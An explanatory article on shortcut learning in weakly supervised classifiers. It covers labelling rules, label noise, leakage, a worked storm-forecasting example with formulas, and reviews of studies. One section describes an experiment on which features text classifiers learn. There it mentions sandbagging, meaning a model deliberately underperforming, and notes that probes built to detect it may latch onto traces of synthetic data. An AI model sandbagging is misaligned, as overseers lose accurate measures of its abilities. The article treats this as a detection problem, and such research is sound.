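# Shortcut learning in weakly supervised models: testing whether a classifier depends on its labelling mechanism or on the target phenomenon

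## What does it mean for a classifier to learn how its labels were made?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as storms into damaging and harmless ones. In supervised classification, developers collect examples that each pair a case with its category, called the label. A learning algorithm then searches for a function that predicts the label from the case's features, which are the measurements used as inputs. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to choose the function that makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. The developers then score that function on a test set of labelled examples that they held out of training.

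Training a classifier takes many labels, and correct labels are often expensive. Developers therefore use *weak labels*, which are cheaper but imperfect labels from a rule, a proxy, a database or another model. They want the classifier to detect a *target phenomenon*, such as whether a storm does damage, but they train it on the output of a *labelling mechanism*, the whole process that produced the weak labels, including the choice of which cases to label. A classifier can predict weak labels almost perfectly by learning to reproduce the labelling mechanism, yet still detect the target phenomenon poorly. Checking for this generally requires *independent labels*, which record the target phenomenon without using the labelling mechanism.

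### Rules that vote or abstain

Weak supervision took its modern form when Ratner, De Sa and colleagues proposed in *Data Programming* (2016) that users write small programs instead of labelling cases one at a time. Each program is a *labelling rule* (labelling function in the literature) that takes a case and returns 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means it abstains. *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026) illustrates this with a typical rule for sorting reviews, which votes positive if the text contains "excellent", negative if it contains "terrible", and abstains otherwise.

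Several rules will overlap and contradict one another, so a second component, the label model, combines their votes. Majority vote is the simplest choice. Ratner and colleagues instead fit a statistical model in which each rule has some probability of voting and some probability of being right when it votes. Without true labels to measure these probabilities, they choose the values that make the observed agreements and disagreements between rules most likely. The fitted model gives each case a probability of being positive, and the final classifier trains on those probabilities. They prove that, under certain conditions, the classifier's error shrinks with the number of unlabelled cases at the same rate as it would with hand-labelled ones.

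One of those conditions is that the features carry no further information about the true class once the votes are known. If that holds, no classifier can do better than one that reproduces the combined votes. Taken literally, the condition also implies that the features cannot help classify a case on which every rule abstains. Developers usually hope instead that the classifier will learn patterns the rules ignore and handle cases the rules cannot.

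Cases on which every rule abstains tend to be removed before the classifier is trained. Majority vote gives them no label (*Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision*, 2022), and in the pipeline described in *Label Augmentation with Reinforced Labeling for Weak Supervision* (2022), the label model filters them out. They are the clearest examples of *ambiguous cases*, which are cases on which the rule abstains or which lie close to its threshold.

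### An invented storm forecaster

The following example and its numbers are invented. A weather service wants a model that forecasts whether a storm will bring damaging wind. Confirmed damage reports are scarce because someone has to go and inspect the trees and roofs, so the developers label the training storms with a single rule based on radar reflectivity, which measures how strongly rain and hail return the radar's signal. The rule labels a storm positive above 60 dBZ (the unit of reflectivity) and negative below 45 dBZ, and it abstains in between. Reflectivity is also one of the model's inputs, along with Doppler wind speeds and the temperature and humidity of the surrounding air. Damage surveys supply independent labels for 1,000 storms that the developers kept out of training.

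| Reflectivity | Weak label | Storms | Storms with damage in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 60 dBZ | positive | 200 | 130 |
| 45 to 60 dBZ | none (rule abstains) | 300 | 90 |
| Below 45 dBZ | negative | 500 | 40 |

The rule is reasonable, since damage follows 65% of the storms above 60 dBZ and only 8% of those below 45 dBZ. But hail returns a strong signal whether or not the wind is dangerous, which accounts for many of the 70 storms labelled positive that caused no damage. In a dry microburst, rain evaporates as it falls and chills the air, which then plunges to the ground and can flatten trees even though the radar echo is weak. The 70 false positives and the 40 damaging storms labelled negative are *conflict cases*, on which the weak label and the independent label disagree.

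Researchers have often trained real severe-weather models on storm reports, which have their own labelling mechanism. *Using Machine Learning to Calibrate Storm-Scale Probabilistic Guidance of Severe Weather Hazards* (2020) describes the reports as error-prone but the best available record of individual hazards. *Generative ensemble deep learning severe weather prediction from a deterministic convection-allowing model* (2023) notes that they may carry regional and population bias.

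### Shortcuts

A model that only recovers the reflectivity rule has learned a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. An overfitted model fails even on new data drawn in the same way as its training set. A shortcut works on such data but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set, while the intended solution works on both.

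In a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new images with the same layout very well but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, because it had learned position. Shape, position and even the number of white pixels would each have worked on images with the original layout, so no test on such images could have shown which one the network had learned. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the scan. Combining the hospital with its pneumonia rate gave reasonably good predictions. They recommend checking whether a baseline that ignores the intended features does surprisingly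 well. For weak labels, the natural baseline is a *shortcut-only model*, which is trained on the suspected feature alone.

In weak supervision, a *shortcut feature* is an input that predicts the weak label through the labelling mechanism but does not track the target when the label and target disagree. Reflectivity is one in the storm example, though it fits some definitions awkwardly. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) call a correlation spurious when it connects the target to a feature that is irrelevant to the task. They attribute such correlations either to the world (waterbirds appear over water more often) or to distorted sampling. Reflectivity is relevant, because damage becomes more common as it rises, but the labelling rule makes it a perfect predictor of the label. A good storm model may well use reflectivity,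 but it should give it the weight it deserves as evidence of damage rather than the weight it has in the rule.

### Four faults with similar names

Random label noise and systematic label error are faults in the labels, and leakage is a fault in the inputs or in the design of the test. Reliance on the labelling mechanism is a property of the trained model, so inspecting the data can give reason to suspect it but can't confirm it.

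Random noise is what a tired annotator produces by hitting the wrong key: the error has nothing to do with the case. Suppose that a fraction η of the labels flip in this way, with η below one half. A classifier with true error rate R then disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η = η + (1 − 2η)R.

The first term is the share of examples where the classifier is wrong and the label is intact, and the second is the share where the classifier is right and the label is flipped. The total rises with R. If a fifth of the labels flip, classifiers with true error rates of 5% and 15% disagree with the labels 23% and 29% of the time. Both disagreement rates are higher than the true error rates, but the more accurate classifier still has the lower one. This is why, as Diochnos explains, choosing the classifier with the fewest disagreements remains a sound strategy under random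 noise, given enough examples.

Labelling errors can also be systematic. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) distinguishes errors that are independent of the case, errors that depend only on its true class, and errors that also depend on its features, as when crowd workers mislabel difficult examples. Rules are prone to feature-dependent errors, and *Language Models in the Loop* (2022) warns that heuristics may show more systematic biases and correlations than human annotators do. The storm rule gives a wrong negative label to every damaging storm below 45 dBZ. A model can learn that pattern from its inputs, and more data labelled by the same rule will reinforce it.

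Leakage can occur even when the labels are accurate. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) defines it as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the target that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or pre-processed the data. One of its examples is a study that used blood-pressure drugs as an input for predicting high blood pressure. *REFORMS* (2023) describes a company that released a sepsis model to hospitals nationwide with antibiotic prescriptions among its inputs, although doctors typically prescribe the antibiotics after diagnosing sepsis. When the model has to make a real prediction, such an input is either missing or present because someone has already made the diagnosis.

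Reflectivity passes that check because the forecaster has it before the wind arrives. A developer could therefore find no illegitimate inputs in the storm data and still end up with a model that relies on the labelling mechanism. The boundary is still blurred, because Kapoor and Narayanan's definition is broad enough to include a relationship that the labelling created. *False perfection in machine prediction* (2021) describes the extreme case, in which the inputs include the measurements that define the label. A model can then predict almost perfectly by reconstructing the definition, but a few lines of code applying the threshold would do the same.

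Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when researchers drop borderline cases from a test set, as one study of autism did. Borderline cases are often the hardest to diagnose, so leaving them out makes the score too high. A labelling rule that abstains on ambiguous cases leaves them out of its test set automatically.

Systematic errors in the labelling rule make a model's reliance on that rule harmful. If the rule were right about every storm it labelled, a copy of it would do no harm on those storms. But neither systematic error nor reliance guarantees the other. If the developers withheld reflectivity and everything that could stand in for it, the model would train on the same wrong labels but could not copy the rule.

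### Why a held-out score cannot settle the matter

Developers usually defend a classifier by citing its score on data it was not trained on. In the storm example, they would set aside some storms, apply the rule to them, and count how often the model's output matches the rule's label. The rule labels 700 of the 1,000 storms in the table. A model that copied the rule perfectly would match all 700 labels and score 100%, but it would match the damage surveys on 590 of those storms, or 84%.

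A model that forecast damage without a single mistake would contradict the rule on all 110 conflict cases and so score 84% on the weak labels. It would therefore score lower than the copy on the held-out test. The intended solution does worse here than in the cases that Geirhos and colleagues describe, where it at least ties with the shortcut on an ordinary test. Diochnos distinguishes a model's risk, which is measured against honest labels, from its *disagreement rate* with a faulty source, which is measured against that source's labels.

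A score of 100% also doesn't prove that the model merely copies the labelling rule. A single cut-off at 52 dBZ would get that score, but so would a model that follows the rule on the 700 labelled storms and correctly forecasts damage for all 300 storms in the gap, where a forecaster most needs help. The test can't distinguish the two models because it contains none of those 300 storms.

Knowing how often the rule errs is also not enough to work out the model's accuracy from the score. Suppose that a model departs from the rule on 70 of the positive storms and 40 of the negative ones. The model is right every time if those are exactly the storms that the rule got wrong, but if the rule got all of them right, the model adds 110 mistakes to the rule's 110 and its accuracy on the labelled storms is 69%. In both cases it agrees with the weak labels 84% of the time. *Weak Supervision Performance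 Evaluation via Partial Identification* (Maia Polo, Maity and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that even complete knowledge of how the weak labels relate to the inputs and to the truth does not determine a model's accuracy, precision or recall. Determining them takes a strong extra assumption, such as the condition from data programming that the inputs add no information about the true label once the votes are known. Maia Polo and colleagues expect such assumptions to fail in many situations, so they compute upper and lower bounds instead.

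To narrow the range of possibilities, developers need evidence that did not come from the labelling rule. They can collect independent labels, especially for ambiguous cases. They can also scramble the suspected feature in the test data without changing the trained model (*test-time ablation*), or remove it from the training data and train a new model (*retraining ablation*).

The gap between the two kinds of score can be large. *Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) uses the phrase "circular evaluation" for tests whose labels share a source with the training labels. Vasquez trained subject classifiers on catalogue records from the US Department of Energy. For broad subjects, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1) was about 0.64 against the catalogue's own labels and 0.37 against labels that Vasquez had verified by hand.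 For fine-grained subjects, it fell from 0.54 to 0.03, but the scoring procedure also changed. Because a single reviewer verified 1,000 records, the direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. Such a fall could mean either that the classifier had copied the cataloguing process or that it had simply learned badly from poor labels.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Manual Evaluation Matters*, studied models that extract facts from sentences, such as where a person was born. NYT10, a popular dataset for this task, is labelled by distant supervision, a single-rule forerunner of data programming. If the database Freebase records a relation between two names, sentences from the *New York Times* that mention both names receive that relation as their label. When annotators labelled 9,744 of the test sentences by hand, the automatic labels were correct for only 47.1% of the pairs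 of names.

The ranking of models also changed. Among the most confident predictions, a model built on the pretrained language model BERT scored considerably better than an older network on the automatic labels, but worse on human labels for the same cases. BERT models still had the best overall scores on the human labels. Most of the errors the team checked were facts that the database contains but the text does not support. For example, the model extracted Vienna as Arthur Schnitzler's place of birth from a sentence saying that he wrote a story set in Vienna. Schnitzler was born in Vienna, so a test set that takes its labels from the database counts the answer as correct.

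## Why would a model copy the labelling rule?

A weakly supervised model trains only on inputs and weak labels. Whether it learns the target as well as the labelling rule depends on what information the weak labels add about the target beyond what is in the inputs.

### The best-fitting model is the rule

Take all the labelled cases that share the same inputs x, and suppose that a fraction q of them have a positive weak label. If the model gives these cases a probability p of being positive, its average log loss (the penalty that most classifiers minimise in training) is

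−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

If a fraction q of the cases with inputs x have a positive weak label L, and the model predicts probability p for those cases, average log loss and average squared error are both lowest at p = q. Both losses are calculated from the weak label, not the true label. A model therefore approaches P(L = 1 given x), the probability of a positive weak label given the inputs, if it can set its output separately for each x and has enough labelled cases to estimate each fraction.

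Suppose the rule is deterministic and x includes everything the rule uses, as in the storm example. Every storm at 65 dBZ has a positive label and every storm at 40 dBZ has a negative one, so q is 1 at 65 dBZ and 0 at 40 dBZ, whatever the Doppler wind speeds are. The rule itself is therefore the best-fitting model on the labelled storms. Wind speeds might well separate the 130 damaging storms above 60 dBZ from the 70 harmless ones, but using them to do so would increase the model's training error.

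Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a formula that shows where the information about the target goes. Let t(x) be the probability that the target is present given x. Let m(x) be the chance that a true positive with those inputs gets the wrong label, and k(x) the same chance for a true negative. Then

P(L = 1 given x) = (1 − m(x)) t(x) + k(x)(1 − t(x)).

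At 65 dBZ the rule never mislabels a damaging storm and always mislabels a harmless one, so m is 0, k is 1, and the right-hand side equals 1 for any value of t(x). The right-hand side also doesn't depend on t(x) wherever else m(x) and k(x) add up to 1. Menon and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, because the labels at such an x carry no information about the target. But if the model has access to everything a deterministic rule uses, m(x) and k(x) add up to 1 for every labelled case.

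The copy isn't worthless, since it is as accurate as the rule. But the developers already had the rule.

### When weak labels still teach the target

Weak labels can teach the target if the rule's mistakes have nothing to do with what the model observes. More exactly, within each true class, the weak label must be independent of the model's inputs. Among damaging storms, the ones that the rule labels positive must look just like the ones that it labels negative or leaves unlabelled, and the same must hold among harmless storms. If the rule never abstains, m and k are then constants, and the formula becomes

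P(L = 1 given x) = k + (1 − m − k) t(x).

If m + k is below 1, this increases linearly with t(x), so a model that fits the weak labels perfectly also ranks cases correctly by their chance of being positive.

This reverses the data programming condition of Ratner and colleagues, under which the inputs carry no further information about the rules' votes once the true class is known.

*Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* uses chest X-rays to motivate the condition. The labelling rules are applied to the radiologist's written notes, while the model receives only the image. The condition requires that, among patients who have a disease, the image doesn't help predict how the notes describe it. That can only be roughly true, because a faint shadow is harder for the model to detect and more likely to lead to a note with tentative wording. Particle physicists rely on a closely related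 condition when they train classifiers on mixed samples of collisions.

The condition also lets us convert a score on weak labels into a score on true labels. Balanced error is the average of M, the share of truly positive examples that the model misses, and F, the share of truly negative ones that it classifies as positive. Let a be the share of wrong labels among the weak positives, and c the share among the weak negatives.

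Among the weak positives, a share 1 − a are true positives, and the model misses a fraction M of them. The remaining share a are true negatives. The model correctly calls a fraction 1 − F of these negative, but each one counts as a miss against the weak label. The weak negatives work the same way, which gives

misses among weak positives = (1 − a)M + a(1 − F)

false alarms among weak negatives = (1 − c)F + c(1 − M).

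Independence justifies using the same M and F in both lines, because it means the model treats true positives alike whichever label the rule gave them. Averaging the two lines gives

weak-label balanced error = (1 − a − c) × true balanced error + (a + c)/2.

*Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* credits this formula to earlier work on noisy labels and proves that it still holds when the rule abstains on some cases.

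Suppose a is 0.2, c is 0.1, and the rule labels 1,000 cases positive and 1,000 negative. Among the weak positives, a model with M and F both at 10% misses 80 of the 800 true positives and correctly rejects 180 of the 200 true negatives, so it disagrees with the rule on 260 cases, or 26%. Among the weak negatives, it wrongly flags 90 of the 900 true negatives and correctly flags 90 of the 100 true positives, so it disagrees on 180 cases, or 18%. The average is 22%, which matches 0.7 × 10% + 15%.

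| True balanced error | Weak-label balanced error |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 30% | 36% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |

The two columns rise together, so developers can pick the best model by its weak-label score without knowing a or c. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) shows that this works for balanced error. Developers still need a and c to work out how good the chosen model is, and estimating those generally takes some independent labels.

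Wrong labels are still harmful under this condition. *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* proves a bound on how far the trained model falls short of the best available model. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − a − c) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled cases. If a stricter rule cut a + c from 0.3 to 0.1, the developers could lose about 40% of their labelled cases before the bound got worse, provided the balance of positive and negative labels stayed the same.

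A weaker condition is enough for some purposes. Menon and colleagues let the error rate vary from case to case, but require that at each x it is below one half and the same for true positives and true negatives. The weak label is then more likely to be positive than negative at exactly those x where the true label is, so the same classifier makes the fewest errors on both kinds of label. This result holds only for a cut-off of one half. Balanced error generally requires a different cut-off, and developers would then need to know the error rate at each x to correct for the labelling errors. The storm rule fails the weaker condition too, because above 60 dBZ it mislabels every harmless storm and no damaging ones.

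### How a shared feature breaks the formula

If the model is given the feature that the rule uses, it can copy the rule and reach a weak-label balanced error of zero on the same 2,000 cases. The copy misses 100 of the 900 true positives and wrongly flags 200 of the 1,100 true negatives, so its true balanced error is about 15%. Putting zero into the formula gives a true balanced error of −21%, which is impossible.

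The formula fails because M and F now differ between the two groups. The copy detects every true positive that the rule labelled positive and misses the rest. As in the storm example, choosing a model by its weak-label score favours the copy, even over the model with a true error of 10%.

This gives developers a partial check. Under independence, even a perfect model has a weak-label balanced error of (a + c)/2, or 15% here. If a model's error on new cases is clearly lower, the independence condition has failed and the model has learned something about the rule's mistakes. An error above 15% is inconclusive, because an inaccurate copy of the rule could also have an error that high.

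Withholding the rule's own input from the model may not make the weak label independent of the remaining inputs within each true class. For example, a storm model without reflectivity might still receive an estimate of hail size. Among harmless storms, those with hail are more likely to have a positive weak label, so the label and hail size remain related.

### Why copying is often incomplete

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) that a powerful enough classifier should reproduce the labelling rule exactly on the cases the rule labels and be useless on the rest. In practice, weakly supervised models often beat their rules and do reasonably well on cases the rules left unlabelled.

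Their example is a rule for film reviews that counts the words "incredible" and "horrible", labels the review by whichever is more frequent, and abstains on a tie. A classifier that takes word counts as its input can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible", and zero on every other word. It then matches every weak label but has no basis for classifying the reviews on which the rule abstains.

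Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings. SentenceBERT is a pretrained language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The table shows the worst result from five training runs on the IMDb review dataset.

| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rule's error, where it gives a label | 11% | 33% |
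| Classifier's true error on those reviews | 4% | 35% |
| Classifier's true error where the rule abstains | 16% | 29% |

The classifier corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did much better than guessing on reviews that the rule had left out of training.

Lang and colleagues explain that a classifier can avoid copying the rule's mistakes if it gives similar texts the same label. Suppose the rule labels a negative review positive because it contains "incredible". The rule labels many paraphrases of that review correctly, so the classifier can't fit the one wrong label without getting many correct ones wrong. The same reasoning applies to unlabelled reviews, provided enough similar reviews have correct labels. Lang and colleagues measured how well the mislabelled reviews connected to correctly labelled ones, and found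 a much stronger connection for negative reviews (0.85) than for positive ones (0.50). Their theory therefore guaranteed an improvement on the rule only for the negative reviews.

The pretrained representation and the linear classifier's limited capacity together made the presence of a single word hard to isolate here. A more flexible model can lose that protection. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives conditions under which a strong model can fit almost any set of weak labels nearly perfectly. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, found that large language models overfitted the wrong labels of weaker supervisors on mathematical problems. Limiting capacity can also make a model more likely to copy the rule if the rule is simpler than the target. A threshold on reflectivity is about the simplest possible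 function of the storm data, so a very restricted model would learn it easily.

Stopping training before the model has fully fitted its labels, known as early stopping, can also limit copying. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a very wide "student" network that learns to predict numbers supplied by a narrower "teacher". The student reproduces the teacher's predictions, including its mistakes, if training runs indefinitely, but stopping at the right time can reduce the student's error to roughly the square of the teacher's. For example, a teacher error of 0.1, on a scale where predicting nothing gives an error of 1, could become a student error of about 0.01. They also prove that, in their approximation of the networks' errors, the student's error can never fall below the square of the teacher's.

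The improvement occurs because the student learns the target pattern faster than it learns the teacher's mistakes. In this analysis, the teacher errs only because it is too narrow, and the student can't recover the parts of the target that the teacher could not represent at all. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reports a less favourable result in a different framework, where brief training on weak labels does not converge on the target no matter how much data there is. Early stopping also preserves whatever the model learned first, which for a storm model might well be reflectivity.

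### Which of two features a model learns

A 2026 experiment tested what language models learn when two features fit the training labels equally well. Researchers ran it partly with an automated research system developed at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their opening example, one class of training texts was all code with Spanish wording and the other was all English prose, so a classifier could get every label right by recognising either the language or the presence of code. When the researchers tested the classifier on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

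They repeated this with 37 features, each with two values. Some were surface properties, such as capital letters, a planted random string, or "leetspeak" (writing 3 for e and 0 for o). Others concerned style or content, such as hedging, harmful advice, false claims, and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistake). The features formed 663 usable pairs. The researchers trained on each pair twice, once for each way of matching the two features' values, which made 1,326 contests. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, drawing topics for both classes from the same pool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each passage for both features.

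The main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight language model. The researchers turned it into a classifier either by fine-tuning, which adjusts all of its weights, or by training a probe, which leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear classifier to its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a passage. The main probe used activations averaged over the whole passage.

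Each contest between two features produced a margin, the average log-odds by which the classifier favoured one feature over the other on the two held-out combinations. The researchers then gave each feature a strength score, chosen so that the differences between scores matched the margins as closely as possible. The Elo system in chess works in a similar way. When the researchers left out one pair and refitted the scores, they predicted that pair's winner correctly 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. Text length and topic predicted the winner barely better than chance.

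Leetspeak and language were among the strongest features, while lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and references to being an AI were among the weakest. One test examined whether a classifier relied on emotional tone or on lying. Given a flat passage, false in every sentence, claiming that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides, the classifier put it in the "not emotional" class at odds of about 270 to 1. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuning strengthened all the safety-related features, especially harmfulness.

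This matters for weak supervision because a labelling mechanism often leaves surface traces. The researchers give the example of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Developers who can't find natural examples may generate artificial ones, and the classifier may then learn to recognise text from the generating process. Real weak labels can favour the shortcut even more than this experiment did, because the experiment's two features fitted the training labels equally well, whereas a labelling rule's own input fits the weak labels better than the target does.

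Fine-tuning and probing ranked the features differently, with a rank correlation of 0.63. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved a fine-tuned classifier towards it but hardly affected the probe. Making the losing feature more obvious, for instance by turning every sentence into a lie, moved the fine-tuned classifier's margin by about 3.7 units of log-odds and the probe's by about 0.2. Many margins were between 5 and 20, so even the larger shift often didn't change which feature won.

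Simple geometry explains much of the probe's behaviour. Suppose that switching the first feature on moves the average activation by a vector u, and switching on the second moves it by v. Measured from the midpoint, the two training classes then lie at (u + v)/2 and −(u + v)/2, so a simple probe scores each passage along the direction u + v. A test passage with the first feature but not the second lies at (u − v)/2, and its score is

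(u − v)·(u + v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2.

The model relies on whichever feature moves its activations further. Each feature has a single number, and the margin between two features is the difference between their numbers, as the strength scores assume. No explanation of this kind fits fine-tuning as well, and the researchers could not determine why.

The researchers also have considerable doubts about the project as a whole. A human designed the experiments and wrote the report, but AI wrote much of the code, and nobody reviewed that code in detail. The author thinks it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, gives the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and worries most about the process that generated the passages. The strength scores also have exceptions. For some pairs, reversing which values went together changed which feature won under fine-tuning, and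 when two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave almost every passage the same label. Fine-tuning four other language models gave similar results, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.92, which supports the ranking.

### Why some shortcuts come first

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why networks learn some features before others. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output on another. For a very wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the error splits into separate patterns across the training set, called eigenvectors. Under squared error, the part of the error that follows each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and t is training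 time in suitable units. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, then when the first error has fallen to 1% of its starting size, the second is still at 63%.

Lim and colleagues work out these patterns for a linear network whose training data form clusters. Features that point towards large clusters have large eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner. In Waterbirds, a standard test set for shortcuts, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of landbirds in front of land. The large clusters are therefore those where the background matches the bird.

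The advantage can also last after training has finished. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from the origin, and the points in every cluster have variance s in each direction. The finished network then gives the feature for a cluster with share π of the data a weight of size

π/(s + π).

When s is 1, a cluster holding 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one holding 5% gets 0.05. When s is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Cluster size matters much less when the clusters are tight, so the lasting preference for the majority depends on the spread of the data.

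Earlier work attributed shortcuts largely to the way common training methods tend to maximise the margin, the distance between the training cases and the decision boundary. Lim and colleagues show that the preference for large clusters can persist under a penalty designed to control the margin, so margin maximisation can't be the only cause.

They also tested ResNet-18, a widely used image network, on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities. The shortcut labels aligned more closely with the kernel's leading patterns than the true labels did. In a separate test on handwritten digits with a patch in the corner, enlarging the patch strengthened this alignment. But the researchers chose each shortcut label by inspecting the network's predictions, so a match between the two was to be expected. The theory covers only linear networks and idealised clusters.

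Weak supervision poses a harder problem than the waterbirds example. The few waterbirds photographed over land have correct labels, so training on them pushes the network somewhat towards using features other than the background. When a rule supplies the labels, even the examples it gets wrong carry its label, so they also train the model to follow the rule.

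## Which inputs could give the labelling rule away?

A model can copy a labelling rule only if its inputs contain enough information to reconstruct the rule's output. Before testing a model, developers need a list of inputs that might provide that information. They can draw part of the list from records of the labelling process and use statistical tests to find inputs missing from those records.

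### Tracing a label to its sources

*Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) describes a procedure for cases where a rule computes the labels from some of the inputs. Developers write down the rule and every input it uses, apply it, and tabulate its output against the recorded labels. If the two always agree, they have found the rule. Scattered disagreements suggest that the rule is only approximate or that some other step affected the labels.

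Ben Ammar and Karamti applied this to two public autism screening datasets, which contain each person's answers to ten questions, a total score, and a label for autistic traits. Among 1,054 toddlers, the label is positive exactly when the score is above 3. Among 6,075 older people, a threshold of 6 approximately reproduces the labels. Earlier studies had reported accuracies above 95% on these datasets.

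A model can add up the ten answers, so removing the total score would not solve the problem. Ben Ammar and Karamti therefore also tested models without any of the questionnaire. Their best model using only age, sex, history of jaundice and family history of autism had an AUROC of 0.766. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Even these inputs may reveal something about the labelling, since a person's age shows which of the two thresholds applied.

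Tracing depends on good records. In *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) propose a questionnaire for documenting health datasets. Its questions cover which definition produced a proxy label, which tables and features went into it, and whether healthy and ill patients were recorded on different devices. When they filled it in for MIMIC-III, a widely used and relatively well-documented database of hospital records, they could not find out how the hospital had collected some of the fields.

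Sometimes the labelling rule has been lost. In *Self-Powered IIoT Steam-Trap Condition Monitoring*, Malet, Kong and Aragonés (2026) trained classifiers to recognise six conditions of steam traps, the valves that drain water from steam pipes. The labels came from engineering rules whose numerical criteria the team could not recover. When the team excluded suspect inputs more strictly, cutting the number of inputs from 108 to 81, the macro-F1 score (the average F1 across categories) fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Without the criteria, nobody can tell whether the excluded inputs had revealed the rules or carried real information about faults. Malet and colleagues conclude that they need independent labels to establish whether the classifier diagnoses faults.

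### Inputs that stand in for the rule's own

The list should also include any input that duplicates or approximates what the rule uses. In the storm example, the list starts with reflectivity. It should also include rainfall rate if the developers computed that from reflectivity, and probably the estimate of hail size.

Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction*, reviewed 19 studies for inputs that could reveal the labelling rule. Doctors define chronic kidney disease partly by blood creatinine levels. Hossain and colleagues treat an input as a strong proxy if its correlation with a defining measurement is at least 0.85, whether positive or negative. They also warn that several moderately correlated inputs can together act as a strong proxy.

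A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that k inputs each have correlation r with creatinine and that their errors are unrelated. The squared correlation between creatinine and the best linear combination of them is

kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r²).

Five inputs that each have a correlation of only 0.6 with the labelling variable can together explain 74% of its variance if their errors are independent, which is a combined correlation of 0.86. Each input would still pass a check with a threshold of 0.85. Real measurements usually share some of their errors, so more inputs would be needed to reach the same correlation, but medical datasets often have dozens.

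The 14 studies that Hossain and colleagues rated as high in leakage reported an average accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 80.2% for the other five. Much of that gap may come from differences between datasets. In the review's own controlled comparison, models without the suspect inputs reached 92.5% to 97.5%, and adding defining measurements raised this to between 98.75% and 100%.

Administrative details can also reveal the label. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of a dataset whose positive and negative cases come mostly from different sources. If patient ID numbers run in sequence by source, a model can predict the label from the number. Time since admission can also reveal the label if sepsis patients' records stop at onset while other patients' records run until discharge. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, deciding whether an input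 is legitimate takes knowledge of the field, so a general list of suspect inputs is not enough.

Finishing the list before training anything helps, because it is easy to find excuses for keeping an input after seeing how much it improves the score. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to predict whether a person had ever had a heart attack. They sorted the 39 survey inputs by risk of leakage before fitting any of the models. The two riskiest were an existing diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest CT scan. Removing both lowered the AUROC of every model by about 0.05. Some of that loss may be genuine information, since heart disease leads to heart attacks, and a survey that asks about both at once can't show which diagnosis came first.

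### A trace that nobody would have listed

Edge-IIoTset is a popular dataset for training software to detect attacks on industrial networks, and published accuracies on it often exceed 99%. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, found that much of this performance has nothing to do with attacks. When a message lacks a field, the dataset uses zero as a placeholder. Its creators processed normal and attack traffic separately, and the zero came out as "0" in one set of files and "0.0" in the other.

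Users who follow the instructions that come with the dataset treat seven columns as categories, so their software handles the two spellings as different values. Four of these columns each separate attacks from normal traffic perfectly. Under the standard instructions, five of six ordinary classifiers scored exactly 100%. After Galal gave the placeholders a single spelling and made some other corrections, macro-F1 ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. All the original labels were correct, so checking them would not have exposed the problem.

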